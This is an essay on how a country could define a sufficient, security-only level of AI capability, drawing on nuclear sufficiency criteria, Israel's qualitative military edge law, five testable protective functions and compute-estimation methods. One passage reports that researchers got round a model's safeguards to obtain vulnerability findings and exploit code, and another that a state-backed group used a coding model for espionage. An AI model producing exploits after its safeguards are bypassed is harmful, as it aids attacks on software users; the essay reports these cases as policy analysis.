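# How to define a sufficient level of national AI capability when there is nothing to count

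## What a sufficiency standard is and what counting weapons made possible

A sufficiency standard for artificial intelligence (AI) sets out how much AI capability a country needs for its security, and how to tell whether it has that much. Capability here includes the software, the computers that run it, the ministries, firms and armed forces that use it, and the country's defences against hostile uses of AI.

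Governments seldom define their aims as a sufficient level of capability. They speak of leading, catching up or dominating, which describe a position relative to other countries rather than an amount. Nuclear planners could count warheads and argue about how many were enough. AI has no obvious equivalent, so much of the work of writing a sufficiency standard is finding what could replace that count.

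### Sufficiency, parity and superiority

A household that heats its home with wood has a sufficient woodpile if the wood will last the winter, with some spare for a bad one. It has parity if its pile is about as large as the neighbour's, and superiority if its pile is larger. A family with the biggest woodpile on the street can still run out in February, while another with half as much wood and better windows stays warm until spring.

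For a country, *sufficiency* is a level of capability that meets its stated security needs, so that its security requires no more. *Parity* is rough equality with a rival on a stated measure. *Superiority* is a lead over a rival on a stated measure, and it implies no upper limit.

Sufficiency, parity and superiority can require very different numbers of nuclear warheads. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country expects to deter any attack if 100 of its warheads could still reach their targets after an enemy struck first. If half its warheads would survive the strike and four fifths of those would get past the enemy's defences, it needs 250, because 250 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 100. If the enemy has 1,000 warheads, parity requires 1,000 and superiority requires more than 1,000, and both numbers rise each time the enemy builds more. The sufficient number stays at 250 unless the enemy's new weapons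 change one of the fractions. If they could destroy three quarters of the country's warheads instead of half, it would need 500.

So a country that aims at sufficiency still has to watch its rival closely, but it responds only to changes in what the rival could do to it. American officials have reasoned this way before. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, quantified the damage a retaliatory strike must do, and President Richard Nixon's administration adopted criteria of sufficiency in 1969.

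A *security-only standard* is a sufficiency standard justified solely by the need to protect a country from harm and coercion. Without that restriction, a government could also define sufficiency as enough force to dictate terms to its neighbours.

### The aim such a standard would replace

Official American policy aims at superiority in AI. In January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. On its strategy site, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration says the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and expects whoever has the largest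 AI ecosystem to set global standards.

The vocabulary has since changed, though a new name does not define how much of the technology would be enough. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies are to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official documents, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

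The policy sentence of another order, dated 2 June 2026, commits the government to modernising public and private information systems and hardening them against external threats, protecting intellectual property from theft, and cultivating advanced capabilities. The sentence, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention dominance. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), returns to the language of global leadership.

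The January 2025 order seeks dominance for three purposes, only one of which is security. A sufficiency standard would replace the part of that aim that rests on security. A government could still pursue growth or scientific discovery through AI, but it would have to justify the spending on those grounds. The June order's language on hardening is already closer to what a standard needs, because engineers can test whether a given system withstands a given attack, whereas nobody can say when dominance is complete.

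### What the word "enough" commits a government to

Philosophers have worked on "enough" for decades, mostly in arguments about money and welfare. Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) argues that having enough is what matters morally, and that having the same as others does not matter in itself. Frankfurt adds that "enough" "pertains to meeting a standard rather than to reaching a limit" (quoted in Shields, *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, 2012). A person with enough money may be unhappy, but cannot reasonably blame this on having too little money.

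That remark can be turned into a usable test. A country has enough AI when its government cannot reasonably blame its remaining insecurity on a shortage of AI. The country may still be insecure for other reasons, such as weak alliances or water utilities that run on software nobody has updated in ten years. The remark also shows that sufficiency differs from a cap, because a country may go past the threshold but can no longer justify doing so on security grounds.

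In a 2007 article in the journal *Ethics*, Paula Casal separated two claims that people tend to conflate when they talk about having "enough". Her positive thesis is that it matters a great deal whether each person has enough to escape deprivation. Her negative thesis is that certain further requirements about who gets what, such as equality, are not relevant. Applied to national capability, the positive thesis is that a country should reach the level that protects its people. Advocates of sufficiency and advocates of supremacy both accept this. They disagree only about the negative thesis, which here means that security gives a country no reason to want more capability than the protective level.

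Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, writes that the strict form of the negative thesis faces decisive objections when philosophers apply it among people living at the same time. It does seem odd that once everyone has enough, nothing about the distribution of the remainder could matter. Shields offers a milder replacement, in which the nature of the reasons for giving people more changes once they have enough. This version fits AI better, because more capability past the threshold may still bring new medicines or cheaper services, and a standard that denied this would persuade nobody. The milder version only has to claim that such benefits give a different kind of reason for adding capability.

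Casal also explains why some thresholds look arbitrary and others do not. If benefits form a continuum, with each extra unit worth a little less than the last, there is always some reason for more, so any threshold looks arbitrary. A requirement based on specific harms, such as hunger or lack of shelter, is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met. A drafter who writes "as much AI capability as is useful for security" is treating benefits as a continuum and will never find a stopping point, while one who lists harms to prevent may find one.

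But the comparison with hunger fails in one respect that could undermine the whole project. A country may well need more defence because a neighbour has armed, as the jump from 250 warheads to 500 showed, whereas nobody needs more food because a neighbour has eaten well. If every advance by a rival created a new way to do harm that only an equal advance could counter, the sufficient level would rise with the rival's, and sufficiency would become parity or superiority. The case for superiority depends heavily on AI working this way. Whether it does depends on how attack and defence work for each threat, which the definition of sufficiency cannot settle.

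### What a warhead count was good for

Governments used warhead counts to compare two sides, to add up forces spread over submarines, land-based missiles and aircraft, to set treaty limits, and to check compliance through inspections. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, did all of this with a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads per side and up to 18 on-site inspections a year.

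One number could serve so many purposes because of the properties of warheads. Their effects are roughly known, because physicists can work out what an explosion of a given yield does to a city. Warheads last, so a count still holds months later. Each has one owner and one location, so a warhead in the Russian total cannot also be in the American one. Warheads also have no civilian use, so an inspector who finds one does not have to determine what it is for.

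These properties make even rapid change easy to follow. Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* cites Pentagon estimates that China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020, has about 600 now and could have 1,000 by 2030. Anyone can see the growth from these figures and debate what it means.

However, the count was always partly a convention. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many it could carry. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), points out that a tally of battleships or missiles doesn't show whether their owner can use them effectively. A good unit also doesn't guarantee an agreement. New START is defunct, and Brookings traces the difficulty of replacing it to the arrival of a third large arsenal. The United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China would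 refuse a combined total below the American one. The obstacle is the aim of parity, since warheads can still be counted. A country that aims at sufficiency would still have to plan for two enemies acting together, but it would not need all three countries to accept the same number.

### Why AI offers no such count

Developers *train* an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data until its internal settings, called parameters or weights, give useful results. *Inference* is running the finished model. Training and inference both take *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it.

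Without something to count, countries first lose the ability to compare their capabilities. A model may be superb at finding flaws in software and mediocre at planning the supply of an army, and there is no common unit for weighing one skill against the other. Capability also depends on more than the model. A country with a slightly weaker model and ten times as many chips to run it on may get far more work done, and whether that puts it ahead depends on the kind of work.

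Adding up the models each country has built doesn't measure national capability, because copying a model costs almost nothing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, and within days to weeks Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had built it into their products, as had Tencent and Huawei in China. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) recounts this, along with a case that is even harder to assign to one country. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, roughly four of which were successfully breached. Chinese intelligence was thus using an American firm's model, whereas no country has ever been able to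 use a rival's warheads in this way.

A fixed limit would also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, five months after that disclosure, Anthropic announced that another model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. A treaty that capped cyber capability in 2025 would have been written for much less capable models. By contrast, China's warhead total took years to triple, and the added weapons were of a familiar kind.

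The Mythos case also shows why compliance is hard to check. The model was unreleased, so an outside count of public models a week earlier would have missed it. Inspectors would learn little even from a model they knew about, because it has so many uses. Dodge and Hochberg describe one that writes a legal brief in the morning, drafts a phishing campaign at noon and helps design proteins in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

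The chip is the part of AI that does resemble a warhead. It is a physical object with an owner and a location, it lasts for years, and a model's weights are useless without it. This is the main reason so much AI policy focuses on compute.

### The dispute over counting

In a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg draw the most sweeping conclusion. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. They describe AI as a general-purpose capability and say countries compete over its inputs: compute, chip factories, talent and energy. They argue that chip-hours, model weights and engineers cannot be inspected or capped, and that China would cheat on any agreement. They disclose in a footnote that Claude 4.7, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation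 with one of them. The reasoning can still be judged on its merits, but the passage is not ordinary expert testimony.

Dodge and Hochberg make the charge against both the American and Chinese policy statements of July 2025, but it fits the American one badly. By their own account, Washington had by then set aside the previous administration's rules and committed itself to winning a race, so it was hardly proposing to cap anything. Their remedy is also in tension with their objection. They want strict export controls on chips, cloud access and manufacturing tools, and cite estimates that Western control of such inputs could last another five to ten years. Officials who enforce those controls have to know how many chips went where. If that is possible for export licences, chips are countable to some degree, and the remaining objection is that a hostile government would not let foreigners do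 the counting.

That is a serious objection to a treaty, but it does less damage to a sufficiency standard, which a country can adopt alone. The country has to measure its own protection and estimate what others could do to it, and intelligence services have always made such estimates without anyone's consent. The paper's most serious challenge to sufficiency is Dodge and Hochberg's claim, made almost in passing and without argument, that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". If that held for every threat, no level short of the lead would protect anybody.

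Lewis wants to drop the phrase "AI arms race", and asks how one would measure who is ahead and how better AI turns into national power. He argues that there are so many statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter for strategic advantage, that selective use of them can support any story. He thinks the figures on the whole favour the United States, which has twice as many private-sector AI researchers as China and almost three times the investment, and he regards company revenue and market share as the most reliable signs of success. Those are reasonable measures of business competition but poor measures of safety, because a country's firms could lead the world in sales while its hospitals remained open to any competent hacker. Lewis also denies that either side could use a chokepoint to keep AI from the other. This contradicts Dodge and Hochberg, so people who reject the weapons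 analogy evidently still disagree about what to do about chips.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) offers the most useful criticism for someone drafting a standard. The mirage is the belief that risks to national security grow in proportion to the compute used to train large language models (LLMs), the type behind today's chatbots. According to the paper, the belief took hold after researchers found that performance improved predictably with scale, which made training compute a convenient single measure of how advanced a model was. Export-control agencies already worked with numerical thresholds and shipment licences, and chips suited both. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI cited the danger of biological and cyber attacks, but it too relied on compute, setting its threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Compute had become a *proxy*, something countable used in place of what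 one cares about.

The counterexamples are small systems. Ukrainian forces run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest LLMs, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip. A dataset of Chinese origin called Zhousidun is used to train software to pick out the radars and missile components of American and allied destroyers. Neither comes near a frontier threshold. These cases show that a compute threshold misses some serious military uses, but compute may still be informative about the rest. A model that finds thousands of software flaws, for example, may well be a product of scale.

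Gupta and Reddie's second complaint is that the reasons for a rule can shift when nobody has written down the harm it is meant to prevent. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework that rationed chips and model weights by country. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy, and in December the government approved sales of H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that because there was no stated test of harm, officials could switch from security to commercial arguments without having to show that the danger had passed. A sufficiency standard expressed only as a quantity of chips could drift in the same way, since officials could raise the figure to please an industry as easily as they could lower it.

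## Stating what the capability must protect against

A drafter starts with a list of *protective functions*. Each is one thing the capability must do for the country's security, worded so that an examiner can mark it passed or failed. The drafter then sets quantities of chips or models as means of passing.

### The nuclear list of 1969

American officials once wrote such a list for nuclear weapons. In National Security Decision Memorandum 16, dated 24 June 1969 and then top secret, President Nixon defined "strategic sufficiency" for every agency that dealt with nuclear forces. The text, the National Security Council's *Criteria for Strategic Sufficiency* (1969), fits on one page and has four criteria:

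1. The United States should have high confidence that the forces it could still use after an all-out surprise attack are enough to deter one.
2. The Soviet Union should have no incentive to strike first in a crisis.
3. The Soviet Union should not be able to cause significantly more deaths and industrial damage in the United States than it would suffer itself.
4. American defences should keep the damage from a small attack or an accidental launch low.

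None of them contains a number.

The word "sufficiency" also had a political use, which Michael Krepon describes in Arms Control Wonk's *Sufficiency* (2013). The administration was preparing for arms talks, and the word was meant to satisfy both Moscow, which would never accept American superiority, and sceptics at home, who would be furious if Washington gave it up. When David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, had to explain the term, he said it was "a good word to use in a speech" and added, with an oath, that it meant nothing more. Krepon adds that the standard did not prevent new weapons programmes.

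Packard had a point about the word, but parts of the list could have become real tests. The criterion on small attacks comes closest. Officials could have specified, say, five incoming missiles, set a ceiling on deaths and tested the interceptors. But this criterion was the first to become outdated, because it required agencies to "deploy defenses" and the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles then restricted such defences. The State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* later concluded that the criterion was no longer meaningful. If Nixon had named only the outcome, such as that a single stray missile must not destroy a city, the criterion would have outlived the treaty and planners would have needed other ways to meet it.

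Analysts could also have calculated the comparison of deaths and damage, once somebody had defined "significantly". But the United States could have met this requirement by building weapons that would kill more Soviet citizens, without saving any Americans. The requirement does not belong in a list of protections, because it demands parity in deaths and damage.

The two criteria on deterrence are partly testable. Planners can estimate how many warheads would survive a first strike and what those would destroy, but they can't test whether that prospect would deter anybody. The reviewers admitted that nobody was highly confident of knowing what would deter Moscow or Beijing. McNamara had dealt with this by choosing a level of damage and assuming that it would deter. That assumption may be wrong, but it is explicit, and it lets planners calculate whether a force meets the standard. Anyone drafting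 a standard for AI will need to make a similar explicit assumption wherever a function depends on what an enemy believes.

Overall, the reviewers found the criteria "vague and subject to varying interpretations". That criticism seems fair, but it concerns the drafting, which can be improved.

### Israel's "qualitative military edge"

American law contains a more precise attempt. Since the 1960s American presidents have promised to preserve Israel's "qualitative military edge" over its neighbours, and in October 2008 Congress defined the phrase. The definition, in 22 U.S.C. 2776(h) (*Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports*), describes an ability to "counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" from any state, possible coalition of states or non-state group, while sustaining minimal damage and casualties. That part sets the standard by outcome, but the definition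 also prescribes the means, which are weapons, command systems and intelligence technically superior to the other side's, in sufficient quantity.

Whenever the administration notifies Congress of a proposed arms sale to another country in the Middle East, it must certify that the sale will not harm Israel's edge. For major equipment, it must also explain how Israel could cope with the buyer's improved forces, how the sale would alter the regional balance, what new equipment or training Israel might need, and what further assurances Washington has given. The U.S. Code also requires a continuing "empirical and qualitative" assessment of the edge that allows comparison between years, with a report to Congress every four years and a re-evaluation halfway between reports.

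A drafter could copy much of this for AI. A specific event, the sale, triggers a new assessment, and officials have to explain how the protected country would respond to the sale.

Before the concept became law, two officers who planned Middle East policy for the American Joint Staff criticized it in *U.S. Foreign Policy and Israel's Qualitative Military Edge* (Wunderle and Briere 2008). They called the traditional assessment "a subjective calculation" that mixed military, political and social factors. Israeli officials presented a list of the weapons they found threatening at an annual meeting, but no American intelligence agency did its own yearly review. The officers also asked whom the edge should protect against. Israel counted any foreseeable combination of forces, including an Egypt under some future radical government, whereas American officials preferred to count likely threats in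 the short to medium term. Read literally, the Israeli version would have stopped the United States from arming Gulf states that feared Iran as much as Israel did.

The 2008 law made the assessment compulsory and regular, but it left unclear which enemies to count, because it limits them to "credible" threats while also including a "possible coalition". It also doesn't quantify "minimal" casualties. Its larger fault, as a model for a sufficiency standard, is that it requires superior means. If Israel could defeat every credible attack with minimal damage and casualties, using equipment no better than its neighbours', it would have the protection Congress described but still lack the edge as the law defines it. A security-only standard for AI should keep the outcome in that definition and drop the requirement of superiority.

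### Five functions for AI

The table below is a draft list. "Set" marks each figure a government still has to choose, which is a separate task from deciding what to test.

| Function | Threat | Pass-or-fail test | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation survives a rival's AI | A rival uses AI to find submarines and missile launchers, or to disrupt warning and command | After the worst first strike the rival could make, the remaining force can still do the set level of damage | Hunts for the country's own submarines and launchers by its best AI-equipped trackers; intelligence on the rival's sensors |
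| Essential services keep running under AI-assisted cyberattack | States or criminals use AI to break into power, water, hospital and payment systems | In a full-scale simulated attack, no listed service stays below its set minimum for longer than its set time | Live exercises in which the attackers have the best available AI; records of real outages |
| The country detects and contains biological misuse | Someone uses AI to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen | In unannounced drills, authorities notice by a set day and keep the simulated outbreak below a set size | Disguised test orders to DNA suppliers; response times of laboratories and hospitals; stocks of medicines |
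| Conventional defence holds | AI gives an invader better planning, targeting or drones | Against each named enemy or coalition, forces hold the country's territory for a set time with losses below a set level | War games and field exercises in which the opposing side has the AI that intelligence attributes to the enemy |
| No foreign government can coerce the country by cutting off its AI | A supplier state withdraws models, cloud services or chips | With all AI that foreign governments control switched off without notice, the country passes the other tests for a set period | An inventory of who depends on which system; switch-off drills |

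A country can fail a test for reasons other than a shortage of AI, so after each failure somebody has to ask whether more AI would have changed the result.

For the nuclear function, the obvious worry is submarines, which deter only as long as an enemy can't find them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. A decade would then bring a century's worth of advances. By the time America first deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, sensing would already be more advanced than it had been expected to be at the end of that submarine's life. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows that a submarine's ability to hide this year is little evidence that it will be able to hide in twenty years.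 If an enemy does learn to find submarines, the remedy may be quieter submarines, or more weapons on aircraft and mobile launchers, as well as better AI.

The nuclear function has weak points besides submarines. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of more than 100 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In its foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, note that policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions while armed forces add it to the sensing and warning systems that inform those decisions. An exercise for the nuclear function should therefore include false alarms as well as lost submarines.

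The cyber function requires essential services to keep running even if attackers break in. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government, a case that *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites among the economic costs of cyberattack. A water company that loses a server but keeps the taps running passes. This wording leaves open whether only a better AI can counter a sophisticated one. A stronger model may always find some way in, but a utility with manual controls and tested backups may still pass. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that AI-run campaigns have so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

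The biological function differs because the attacker may not be a state. A lead over China would be little help against a small group running an open-weight model on rented chips. Pruet and colleagues want AI developers to resolve several uncertainties, including how far AI lowers the resources such a group needs. A government can run the drill before this is known, because the drill tests laboratories, hospitals and medicine stocks that would also be needed in a natural outbreak.

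On conventional defence, the drafter has to answer Wunderle and Briere's question and name the enemies. The test then gets harder or easier as those enemies' abilities change, so a rival's progress affects the standard most directly here. The test covers only the country's own territory, since an army that can hold its border doesn't also need AI that would help it invade another country. The evidence has to come from exercises with real units. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the effect of AI on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. Shanahan and Reiner add that military algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, so an exercise with clean data would make the software look better than it is.

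All five tests must be timed and need an examiner. In the survey of practitioners, respondents named speed of response as the biggest gap in defending against AI threats and agreed that the American government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. A country that adopts such a list of tests without building that capacity would have to rely on the companies and ministries being tested to grade themselves.

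### The cut-off of June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most governments had only discussed the danger that the function on cut-offs addresses. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government ordered the company on 12 June to stop access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

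A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against diversion to the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm found a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreigner. The Commerce Department had also advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the order aside.

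Researchers at Amazon had set off the affair by finding a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government published no criteria that would let an outsider judge whether the danger justified the order.

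On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. It covered only Mythos 5, and American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports a post in which Lutnick confirmed this. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing, and was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for a wider group of partners at home and abroad.

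This showed that the means of coercion exist, though it was not itself coercion, because no foreign government had to concede anything to get the models back. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the first letter made no exception for allies, and that President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be shut off overnight. They compare the case with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

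A switch-off drill should be harsher than the nineteen-day cut-off in June. Anthropic's other models stayed available then, so customers could fall back on an older product from the same company. A government that meant to coerce would withdraw those models too, and might hold out for much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access, among other measures. A guarantee may make a cut-off less likely, but it cannot help a country pass a drill that assumes the guarantee has failed.

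Open-weight models can help. The CEPA think tank says one of their attractions is that no country can suddenly ban their use. That holds for a copy already running on a country's own chips. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing could restrict its companies' future releases, in which case the copy would keep working while the attackers' models improved. A country could also pass the drill by never depending on AI, provided its cyber defences can do without it too. The test therefore requires the other functions to hold while the power is off.

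### How the list changes from country to country

Because the leading developers are American, the cut-off function for the United States is mostly about chips, many of which come from factories in Taiwan. But in June American companies also lost both models, on their own government's orders, and a test limited to foreign governments would not cover that. A drafter in Washington might extend the function to any sudden withdrawal, whoever orders it. The drafter must also decide whether "the country" includes its allies. The nuclear review that criticised Nixon's criteria listed deterring attacks on allies among America's objectives, and each ally included makes the conventional and nuclear tests harder to pass.

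China would put more weight on nuclear survival, because its arsenal is smaller and an adversary would need to find fewer warheads to threaten it. Its concern about cut-offs also starts with chips. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes a drive to bring nearly every part of the chip supply chain inside the country in response to American export controls. For China, however, a measure that protects against a cut-off could make essential services easier to attack. Washington's decision to cut the phone maker Huawei off from Western technology, including Google's Android system, showed the risk of relying on foreign software. Yet China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that homegrown software may now be a greater weakness than American sanctions. China benefits when AI finds flaws in global platforms and their makers repair them, but software that only China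 uses gets no such help. A list that left out either function would hide this trade-off.

A country with no frontier laboratory and no nuclear weapons can drop the nuclear function, or ask instead how far it trusts an ally's guarantee. It keeps the cyber and biological functions unchanged, because its hospitals and power stations face the same attackers as everyone else's. The cut-off function becomes the hardest to fulfil. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that Washington can withhold American models at will from countries that depend on them.

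Training a rival model is not a realistic way out for most dependent states. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs at the leading edge multiply by two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China hold about 90 percent of the relevant computing power. They consider control over where models run, on whose data and under whose rules to be within reach. Even Britain, which has nuclear weapons and plans for more public computing power, counts as a dependent state in their terms. It would need all five functions, and for the cut-off function it would be in much the same position as its neighbours.

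### Two faulty entries

Officials who review a draft will try to add to it, and two kinds of addition do particular damage.

The first is an entry with no test, such as "remain strong in AI". Packard's joke fully applies to it. A reader can spot such an entry by asking what result would lead the government to announce that it had failed. For the water supply, it would be the taps running dry for longer than the set time. No result would show a failure to "remain strong", so a minister could claim success in any year while also asking for more money.

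The goal "stay ahead of China in AI" has no stopping point, though one can at least compare the two countries' models on a given day. It would require more capability even after a Chinese advance that posed no new danger. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* quotes an American aim with the same fault, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

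An official who wants "stay ahead" on the list may still have a serious reason, which we can find by asking what would happen to the country if it came second. If the official answers that a rival could then locate every submarine, the nuclear function already covers that worry, and the exercises can test whether only a lead would prevent it. If so, the standard would have to require a lead in submarine detection and concealment for as long as that result held. The result would not establish that the country needs a lead in anything else.

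## Measuring a country's AI computing power

A government has to know whether it has enough compute to pass the tests, and how much a rival could use against it, even though none of the five protective functions is defined by a quantity of chips. Compute is the easiest part of AI capability to count. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cites four reasons that Sastry and colleagues gave in 2024: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Large data centres are hard to hide, the owner of a chip can keep others from using it, and chips can be counted.

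The concentration of the AI chip supply chain is the biggest help to an analyst measuring a country's computing power. One firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips need, one company makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and three firms supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. The analyst can therefore start a national total from the accounts of a few companies instead of searching the world for data centres.

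### From sales figures to a national total

Chipmakers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so analysts usually estimate sales from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method used by the research group Epoch AI. AMD, an American competitor of Nvidia, took in just over $5 billion from AI chips in 2024, and reports put the price of its main model between $10,000 and $15,000. If AMD had sold only that model, it would have sold between 333,000 and 500,000 chips. The full estimate also allows for the mix of models. Amazon designs chips for its own data centres, so the analysts start from satellite data and company statements instead. These indicate about 1.3 million of its Trainium2 chips at two campuses, from which the analysts infer a total of 2 to 3 million.

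Chips differ too much for a raw count to be meaningful, so the next step is to convert them into a common unit. For a long time that unit was the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation is a calculation on numbers stored in eight binary digits, which is precise enough for much AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents.

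Huawei's output is also smaller when measured in H100 equivalents. Josh You and colleagues estimate that Huawei made about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2025. Each performs roughly 1,550 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against about 1,980 trillion for an H100, so together they are worth a little under 500,000 H100s. Huawei has not published an 8-bit rating for the 910C, so the analysts assume it is double the 16-bit rating.

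A reader who doesn't convert chip counts into computing power could get even the direction of change wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* sets out a deliberately generous projection in which Huawei's production rises from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Measured in computing power, however, that production falls from about 5 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent, because Nvidia sells more chips and better ones.

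More recent estimates use *B300 equivalents*, which work the same way but take a newer Nvidia chip as the unit. A chip with half the throughput of a B300 counts as half a unit. Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) gives the example of the B30A, which offers half the B300's performance at half the price, so a buyer who can get enough B30As loses very little by using them instead of B300s.

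The analyst then assigns the chips to owners. Epoch AI credits a chip to the company that owns it, even if another company rents it, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have very little computing power. Timing adds uncertainty because Nvidia records a sale when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data centre.

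Finally, the estimate needs an error range. Epoch AI calculates one by recomputing the total many times, each time drawing a plausible value for every uncertain input, such as price or number of units. For Huawei's 2025 chips, the median is 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval is narrower than the range of the sources' estimates. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's total output for 2025 at 200,000 chips, or about 160,000 H100 equivalents even if all of them were 910Cs. Josh You and colleagues exclude this figure because it is an outlier and may cover only chips made entirely within China. Their reasons are sensible, but an interval reflects the inputs the modeller accepted, and a drafter who copies it into a standard should know which ones the modeller rejected.

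### Chips that nobody reported

Smuggled chips are the largest gap in the Chinese figures. *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's work on national shares, gives a separate estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

Some of the evidence comes from mismatched customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Other estimates use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips over those two years. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Converting gigawatts into H100 equivalents requires knowing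 which chips they were, since newer ones do more work per watt.

Analysts can check such totals by estimating both supply and demand. The newsletter ChinaTalk did this in two articles that share the main title *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The first tries to count every chip that China obtained by any route. In the second, Corvino asks how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their known models. A supply count misses hidden purchases, and Corvino concedes that a demand count always misses some uses the analyst did not think of. Both errors make the total too low, so agreement between the two methods would not prove that either was complete. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures based on verified Chinese systems as lower bounds for a similar reason.

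### Ten to one, or six, or eleven

In December 2026 Pilz and Khan published *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They estimate that the five American developers with the most compute average 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the top five in China average 130,000. The ratio is about 10 to 1, with an 80 percent interval from 6 to 18.

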